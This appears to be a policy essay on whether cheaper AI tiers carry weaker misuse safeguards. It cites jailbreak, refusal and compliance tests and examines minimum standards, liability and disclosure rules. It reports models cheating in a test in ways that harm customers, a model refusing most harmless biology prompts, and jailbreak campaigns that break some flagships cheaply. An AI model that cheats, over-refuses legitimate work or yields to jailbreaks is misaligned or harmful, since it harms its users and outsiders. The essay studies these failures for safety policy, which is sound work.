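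Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs. Gray Swan's figures for two newer Google models are lower, at 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. Flash belongs to Google's faster, less expensive line, but it is also from an older generation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of price from that of age. OpenAI's Astra and Sol are a better guide because they are from the same generation. Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Sol in 1.1 percent, a difference too small to mean much.

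These results shouldn't count as evidence about safeguards against misuse, because a model could do well on the cheating test and badly on a misuse test, or the reverse. In the cheating test, the customer hasn't asked for anything harmful and is often the one who suffers. A business that finds its files missing can switch to another provider, so an AI company has a commercial reason to prevent cheating on every tier. It has much less commercial reason to prevent its models from helping with weapons, because the victims are mostly people who aren't its customers.

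### Anthropic's models and the cost of false alarms

Claude Opus 5.5 costs about half as much as Fable 5.2, but SecureBio notes that Anthropic released it with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, the flagship on general sale before Fable 5.2. In tests from early October to early November, Opus 5.5 refused about 99 percent of the hazardous biology prompts. On October 29 it answered only 37.3 percent of the harmless and borderline prompts. A week later it answered 56.7 percent of them, while its refusal rate on hazardous prompts barely changed.

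So Anthropic did not remove the protection from its second most expensive line. Biologists frustrated by Opus's refusals of harmless prompts would have gained little by paying twice as much for Fable, which had similar classifiers, so Anthropic was probably not using those refusals to sell upgrades. Opus users later got more of their questions answered without having to upgrade.

Comparing Haiku with Opus would reveal more, because Haiku is Anthropic's lowest tier. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 at a lower safety level than Opus 4.1 because it judged Haiku less dangerous. If the lower level comes with lighter safeguards, Haiku should refuse fewer hazardous prompts than Opus and raise fewer false alarms. That result would fit both the capability view and the view that cheap tiers get weaker safeguards. To distinguish between them, a tester would also have to measure how useful Haiku's answers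 are to someone planning harm.

The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis could help compare tiers because it distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the service around it. If a company left a classifier off its cheap tier, this breakdown could reveal the omission even if the two tiers had similar overall scores.

### The same model, free and paid

Comparing free and paid access to the same model removes differences in size and training. Failure-First sent identical harmful prompts to the free and paid versions of seven models. Its *Safety as a Paid Feature* (2026) gives detailed results for four.

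| Model | Free version complied | Paid version complied | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 0.004 |
| Devstral | 37.5% | 0% | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 8.9 points more often than paid | – | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36.1% | 77.8% | 0.006 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the free and paid versions were really equally likely to comply.

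In the headline result, for DeepSeek R1, the free version complied with 12 of 18 prompts and the paid version with 3. The p-value of 0.004 in the table implies that the two versions differed on nine prompts and that the free one complied every time. If chance alone decided which version complied, all nine differences would go in the same direction only about once in 256 trials. Under a broader definition of compliance, the versions differed on 12 prompts, again all in the same direction. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but 18 prompts are too few to say how large the gap would be on other requests.

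Testing seven models raises the chance that at least one result is a fluke. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.007. Of the four models in the table, only DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B meet that standard, and their results go in opposite directions. The paid version of GPT-OSS-120B was more willing to help with harmful requests. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B showed a similar reversal.

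The free version complied more often in five of the seven cases. Failure-First reports that this isn't statistically significant (p = 0.23). That p-value counts only splits at least this unfavourable to free versions. Counting splits at least as lopsided in either direction, as the p-values in the table do, would raise it to 0.45.

The Llama result shows how easily such a test can go wrong. An early draft, based on 203 prompts, reported that the free version was less safe by a ratio of 3.75 to 1. It counted 45 cases in which only the free version had complied, but in 29 of them the paid service had returned an error or an empty answer, which the analysis treated as a refusal. After Failure-First removed the unusable answers, only the free version complied on nine prompts, and only the paid version complied on five. Failure-First published the correction prominently, which makes its remaining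 results more believable.

It is also unclear how far the results of this experiment apply to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. All four models in the table have downloadable weights, so many companies can host them, and the experiment compared the free and paid services of such hosts. A host can limit usage and slow responses to get free users to start paying. Few people would upgrade to get more refusals, so if a host's free service is less safe, the reason is more likely to be saving money than screening.

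### Whether compression weakens refusals

Hosts often save money by compressing a model through quantization, which stores the model's billions of numbers with less precision so that it needs less memory. Failure-First suggests that free services may use more heavily compressed versions, and that this could unintentionally weaken refusals.

Suppose the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.1. If refusal training moved one of the numbers from 0.42 to 0.44, both would be rounded to 0.4, and the effect on that number would disappear. But if training moved it from 0.44 to 0.46, the stored number would change from 0.4 to 0.5, exaggerating the effect. Over billions of numbers, many such errors could cancel out. The rounding also affects everything else the model has learned, so there is no reason in principle why refusals should suffer more than arithmetic. But if refusal training makes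 only small adjustments, those may be easier to lose.

Failure-First's results are inconclusive because the hosts don't disclose how they run their models. Free services might also leave out safety instructions that the paid ones add to each conversation, or skip some filters. The GPT-OSS-120B result fits poorly with the compression theory. If free services compress models more and compression weakens refusals, the free version should have complied more often, but it complied less than half as often as the paid one. A proper test would run the full and compressed versions of a model with the same prompts, instructions and filters.

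If compression weakens refusals, free users get less protection for a reason that Mussa and Rosen's theory doesn't cover. The host might not know it had made refusals less reliable, especially if it checked the compressed model only for speed and accuracy.

### Developers differ more than tiers do

The choice of developer appears to affect protection more than the choice of tier. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI tested how much it would cost an attacker, under identical conditions, to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the jailbreak attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. Buying a leading model therefore did not guarantee strong safeguards.

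Gray Swan's figures allow a rough comparison of the two gaps. Switching from Astra to the cheaper Sol raises an attacker's chance of success with a biological request by 0.4 percentage points. Switching from Sol to Google's Gemini 4 Neon raises it by 2.9 points. For chemical weapons, the same switches raise it by 0.9 and 3.4 points.

SecureBio also found a large gap. In early November, Opus 5.5 refused about 99 percent of hazardous biology prompts, while xAI's Grok 4.7 refused about 80 percent, down from 88.5 percent a month earlier. Grok did much better than Opus on harmless prompts, answering at least 97 percent of them, so part of the gap comes from how each company balances the risk of answering hazardous prompts against the risk of refusing harmless ones.

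Grok 4.7 is also cheaper than Opus 5.5, which illustrates how studies that pool models from many companies can mislead. If companies with strict safeguards charge more, safety will appear to rise with price even if no company puts weaker safeguards on its own cheaper models.

Failure-First found something similar in its wider collection of 133,722 test results from 207 models. The provider explained 57.5 times as much of the variation in attack success as model size did. Size is only a rough stand-in for price, and the collection isn't a sample of what people buy. But the ratio is so large that the conclusion would probably hold even with considerable error.

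Mussa and Rosen's theory concerns differences among the products one seller offers, so it can't explain why leading models from different companies are so unequally protected. The view that companies neglect harm to outsiders is more useful here, because companies may differ in how much of that harm they count as their own.

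## What minimum standards, liability and disclosure would change

A government that wants better safeguards on cheap AI models should first ask why they are weak. If a seller weakens them to push customers toward more expensive versions, a rule about the quality or price of its versions can help. If buyers can't tell how good the safeguards are, publishing test results may be enough. But if the safeguards mostly benefit people other than the buyers, even well-informed buyers won't pay for them, so the government has to require them or make the seller pay for the harm.

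### Rules for a monopolist

Besanko, Donnenfeld and White (1987), in *Monopoly and Quality Distortion*, compared remedies for the distortion that Mussa and Rosen described. One is a minimum quality standard, which forbids a seller to offer any version below a set quality. They found that such a standard could raise or lower total welfare, because some buyers may lose the product altogether. Another is a price ceiling, which leads the monopolist to improve quality at the low end and raises welfare if the ceiling is slight enough.

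*The Multiproduct Firm, Quality Choice, and Regulation* (1988) shows that a minimum quality standard leaves the top version's quality unchanged, while a price ceiling lowers it.

In the running example, the seller charges law firms 64 for a version with 3 units of safeguards, while the student version has 1. Suppose a regulator caps prices at 48.4. The seller can no longer charge law firms for all the quality they were getting, so it cuts the top version's capability from 8 to 6.4 and its safeguards from 3 to 2.4. It also raises the student version's safeguards from 1 to 1.2. Improving the student version still tempts law firms to switch to it, but the seller can now keep them by improving the top version instead of cutting its price. An improvement that law firms value at 1 costs the seller only 0.8, while a price cut worth 1 to them would cost it 1, so the seller loses less by improving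 the student version than it did before the cap.

This is a bad trade for outsiders. If each unit of safeguards is worth 4 to them, they gain 0.8 per student and lose 2.4 per law firm. A price cap reduces the distortion caused by screening, but it gives the seller a reason to skimp on the most capable model.

Besanko and colleagues also studied rate-of-return regulation, which limits a firm's profit to a set percentage of its capital. It raises quality for both groups if high-quality goods need relatively more capital, and lowers quality for both if low-quality goods do. Flagship models probably need more capital than cheap ones, so the regulation would probably raise quality for both groups, but a regulator would have to decide how much of a shared data centre to assign to each model.

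A floor can also have no effect. *Does Monopoly Undersupply Product Quality?* (Lambertini, 1998) studies a monopolist that sells a limited number of versions. Suppose buyers' types are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the seller offers two versions. The monopolist picks qualities 4 and 8, the same as a planner would. The planner would sell quality 4 to types 2 to 6 and quality 8 to everyone above. The monopolist prices so high that only types 6 to 8 buy quality 4 and only types above 8 buy quality 8. A floor of 4 changes nothing, because both versions already meet it and the problem is who gets each one. However, Lambertini found that the monopolist does lower quality when the market is rich enough for it to serve everyone.

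### A floor in the running example

Suppose there are equal numbers of students and law firms, and a regulator sets a minimum standard for safeguards on every version. The student version's capability stays at 4.

| Floor | Price of student version | Profit per student | Rent left to each law firm | Seller's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seller chooses 1) | 26 | 17.5 | 9 | Keeps it |
| 2 | 28 | 18 | 10 | Keeps it |
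| 3 | 30 | 17.5 | 11 | Keeps it |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 12 | Keeps it |
| 5 | 34 | 13.5 | 13 | Keeps it |
| 6 | 36 | 10 | 14 | Withdraws it |

A floor of 2 removes the distortion if we count only buyers and the seller. Law firms gain 1 each, while students gain nothing because the price of their version rises by what the extra unit is worth to them.

The seller keeps the student version as long as the profit on each student covers the rent left to each law firm:

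16 + 2s − s²/2 ≥ 8 + s

This holds up to s = 1 + √17, or about 5.1. The efficient level, counting the effects on outsiders, is 6. Setting the floor there therefore eliminates the cheap tier, while a floor of 5 keeps it and achieves most of the benefit.

The highest floor at which the seller keeps the student version depends heavily on the mix of customers. With two law firms for every student, the seller withdraws that version at any floor above 2. With nine students for every law firm, the seller keeps it up to a floor of about 8, so it would survive a floor set at the efficient level of 6. A floor is therefore least likely to eliminate a mass-market tier, where weak protection also does the most total harm.

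Whether a floor makes the seller withdraw the student version also depends on what the safeguards cost. If they cost nothing to copy, the student version's profit grows faster than the rent as the floor rises, and no floor would make the seller withdraw it. The risk of withdrawal comes from safeguards with a running cost, such as a filter that costs more than Luna's tokens. If the floor specifies how well a model must resist attacks but lets the company choose the method, the company can use a cheap probe where it works as well as the filter.

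### Where the users go

When the seller withdraws the student version at a floor of 6, no student moves up to the top version, because it costs 82 and is worth only 60 to a student. Some students stop using AI, and others switch to a rival or run an open-weight model.

Suppose a student using a model without safeguards causes outsiders an average harm of 28, and each unit of safeguards reduces that harm by 4. The unregulated student version has 1 unit, so the harm is 24. A floor of 5 units reduces it to 8. Under a floor of 6, students either give up AI and cause no harm, or switch to an unprotected model and cause the full 28. Counting only harm from students, the floor of 6 is better than the floor of 5 if fewer than two in seven students switch, and worse than no floor if more than six in seven do.

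These averages mix fraudsters with users who would be harmless on any model, such as students who want help with an essay. Fraudsters matter most, and they have the strongest reason to look for an unprotected model. But that model has to be good enough for the job, and running a large open-weight model takes money and some skill. A minimum standard for hosted models therefore does the most good where open-weight models are still too weak to help an attacker. It does much less good against phishing emails, which open-weight models already write well.

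### Floors when firms compete

A minimum standard is more likely to work in a competitive market. In *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, Ronnen (1991) studied firms that pay a fixed cost for quality and then compete on quality and price. Without regulation, they keep their products far apart in quality, because close substitutes lead to price wars. A minimum standard forces the low-quality firm to improve. The high-quality firm already meets the standard, but it also improves to keep its product different from its rival's. The quality gap still narrows, so price competition intensifies and prices fall relative to quality.

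In Ronnen's model, every consumer is then better off and more people buy, the opposite of what happens when the monopolist withdraws. Ronnen adds that the case for a standard is stronger when high quality also benefits people other than the buyer, as with safety products.

The fixed-cost assumption fits refusal training and the design of classifiers, though not the cost of running them. The assumption that firms compete on price is less secure. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, let firms compete on quantity instead and found that a mild standard lowers total welfare. AI companies post prices and cut them to win customers, as in Ronnen's model, but they also commit to computing capacity long in advance, which is closer to Valletti's. A large enough benefit to outsiders could justify a minimum standard in either case, but whether all buyers also gain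 depends on how the firms compete.

### Liability for harm to outsiders

A floor sets the same minimum for every version, so a floor of 5 still leaves the top version 2 units below its efficient level of 7. Liability can do better because the seller decides where extra protection is worth the cost.

In the earlier example, a seller that pays for all the harm to outsiders provides 5 units on the student version (2 + 4 − 1) and the efficient 7 on the top version (3 + 4). The student version is still 1 unit below its efficient level because liability doesn't change the seller's reason for screening.

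Paying for the remaining harm can also make the seller withdraw the tier. The top version's 7 units prevent all of the original 28 in harm, while the student version's 5 units leave 8. After paying for that harm, the seller earns 5.5 per student, but keeping the student version on sale means giving up 13 in rent to each law firm. The seller drops the version, even though its benefits exceed its total costs, including harm to outsiders, by 5.5 per student. The rent lowers the seller's profit but is only a transfer to law firms, so it isn't part of those total costs. With nine students for every law firm, the seller would keep the version and give it about 5.9 units.

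A negligence rule avoids some of this because a company pays only if its protection fell below the level the law requires. If that level is 5 for the student version, the seller can meet it, owe nothing and still come out 0.5 ahead by keeping the tier. Outsiders then bear the remaining harm of 8. To decide what level of care to require for each tier, a court would also need the same information a regulator needs to set a floor.

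Liability rules have so far been hard to pass. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California dropped liability provisions from its 2025 AI safety law before passing it, and that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

### Disclosure by tier

Requiring companies to publish reliable safeguard results for each tier would help if buyers understood and used them. In the running example, making invisible safeguards visible raises them from 0 to 1 on the student version and from 0 to 3 on the top version, but the efficient levels are 6 and 7. Disclosure helps buyers pay for protection they want for themselves, but it doesn't make them want more protection for strangers.

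Disclosure can even do harm when buyers dislike a safeguard. A table showing which tier has the fewest classifiers would help both a frustrated security researcher and a criminal choose a model. A government could reduce that risk by giving the details to regulators and publishing only overall results.

Disclosure helps outsiders more if other people use the information. A journalist can embarrass a seller that protects its cheapest model poorly, an insurer can charge it more, and a court can compare its safeguards with a competitor's. Each of these actions makes the seller bear more of the harm.

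To be useful, the results need to separate a model's abilities from its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should publish test results from both before and after adding safeguards, because either set alone can mislead. This matters especially for cheap tiers, because if Luna gives little help with a cyberattack in a test, its safeguards may be working or it may just be bad at hacking. With both sets of results for every tier, outsiders could see whether a company had matched its safeguards to the danger.

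### Which models the laws reach

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is mainly a disclosure law. According to a California Assembly analysis, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report when they release a model. The law does not prescribe a particular standard of protection, so a company could disclose that its cheapest model has weak safeguards and still comply.

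Cheap models may not be covered in any case. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning applied to an earlier model, so the total for a cheap model made by modifying a flagship would include the flagship's training, while the total for a small model trained separately would not. The strictest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

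This threshold excludes far more than the cheapest models. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread about the disclosure, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there guesses that Mythos and Fable exceeded the threshold while several Opus models fell below it. If so, California's duties for frontier models apply to Anthropic's flagship but not to Haiku, Sonnet or some models in Opus, its second most expensive line.

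The law also has a narrow subject, catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Ordinary fraud, where a cheap tier's low price matters most, would usually fall outside that definition even if the compute threshold were much lower.

The European Union's AI Act applies to lower tiers than California's law does. According to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained*, it covers every provider of a general-purpose model and adds duties for models with "systemic risk", with a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. The duties for every provider mostly concern documentation and copyright, so they don't set a minimum standard for safeguards. The additional duties include testing a model and reducing its serious risks. A Claude model trained with half of California's threshold would still be at five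 times the European one, but a small model could be under both.

Federal policy is less settled. Reuters reported in December 2026 that minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, under a voluntary White House accord with six AI companies. Such standards could affect all of a company's tiers, but they need not specify how well any tier must resist misuse. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of them law. All three are aimed at frontier AI, so their effect on cheap models would depend on how they define it. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That sounds like the liability in the running example, but it seems to fit an agent that breaks into a system by itself better than a model that writes a phishing email at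 a customer's request.

Defenders of California's approach give reasons for its limits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* approves of the clear scope that the thresholds provide but says the definition of a frontier model could be better. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main questions in implementing the law.

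That choice is due for review, since the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It has to consider whether a company could tell in advance that a rule would apply, and whether outsiders could check. Revenue meets both criteria well, but capability is hard to judge in advance because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. One compromise would be to use training compute and revenue to decide which companies are covered, and then apply the duties to every model those companies sell. A rule meant to catch screening has to cover all of a company's models because screening happens among them.

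California may go beyond disclosure. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. These would be true minimum standards and could apply to cheap tiers, but for now they are only recommendations.

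### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets out the nearest thing to a published minimum for resistance to misuse. A model meets its Minimal Standard for Safeguards if widely available jailbreaks, and easily found combinations of them, can't reliably get it to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several developers already use, so a model that fails lacks protection its competitors have. A model that passes isn't necessarily secure, because the first version leaves out, for example, attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which can work better against strong defences but cost more.

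FAR.AI tested four leading models with 1,500 combinations of jailbreak techniques and counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in a domain. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

All of these were flagships. The testers also tried some earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which is less capable than Fable 5 and also withstood the tests. But they tested no Haiku, Sonnet, Terra or Luna, so the results don't show whether a developer whose top model passes would also pass with its cheapest. The same method could be used on cheaper models, though the settings would need care. Timm and colleagues mostly ran models at high reasoning levels, which generally make them harder to jailbreak. Customers on cheap tiers often use low levels,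 and a minimum standard should apply to the settings people use.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI. This would act as a minimum standard for one large customer, and it needs no new law. To help outsiders, though, the requirement would have to cover every model a supplier sells. Otherwise the supplier could protect only the version the government buys.

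### Uniform floors or floors set by capability

The usual objection to a single minimum standard for all models is that it wastes effort on weak ones. Blocking a model's advice on nerve gas achieves little if the advice is useless, and chemistry students still have legitimate questions blocked by mistake.

The earlier case in which harm to outsiders rises with capability supports this objection. In that case, the efficient levels are 4 for the student version and 7 for the top version. A uniform floor of 5 puts the student version 1 unit above its efficient level and leaves the top version 2 units below. Separate floors of 4 and 7 bring both versions to their efficient levels, and the seller keeps the student version because it would withdraw it only if the floor reached 5.1.

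Capability floors need reliable measures of how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare across models, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. A regulator who borrowed the thresholds in AI companies' own capability frameworks would let each company help set its own floor.

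Some simple substitutes are misleading. Kaplan's article discusses using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, to set limits on AI development. Pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model learns through reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at writing code. A cheap model that gained its hacking ability in that later stage could look harmless by this measure.

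Thresholds can also give a seller another reason to limit the capability of its cheap tier. The seller already gains by doing so, and it gains more if staying just under a threshold also spares it the cost of stronger safeguards. This may not be bad for outsiders, since a weaker model can do less harm, but honest users would get a worse model than they would have been willing to pay for.

The case for holding every tier to the same minimum standard is much stronger for harms that take little skill, such as scam messages or bad advice to a distressed teenager. A sensible rule would therefore set one minimum standard for harms that any model can cause and stricter standards for dangerous abilities. It would also test what an attacker could achieve with each model on a given budget.
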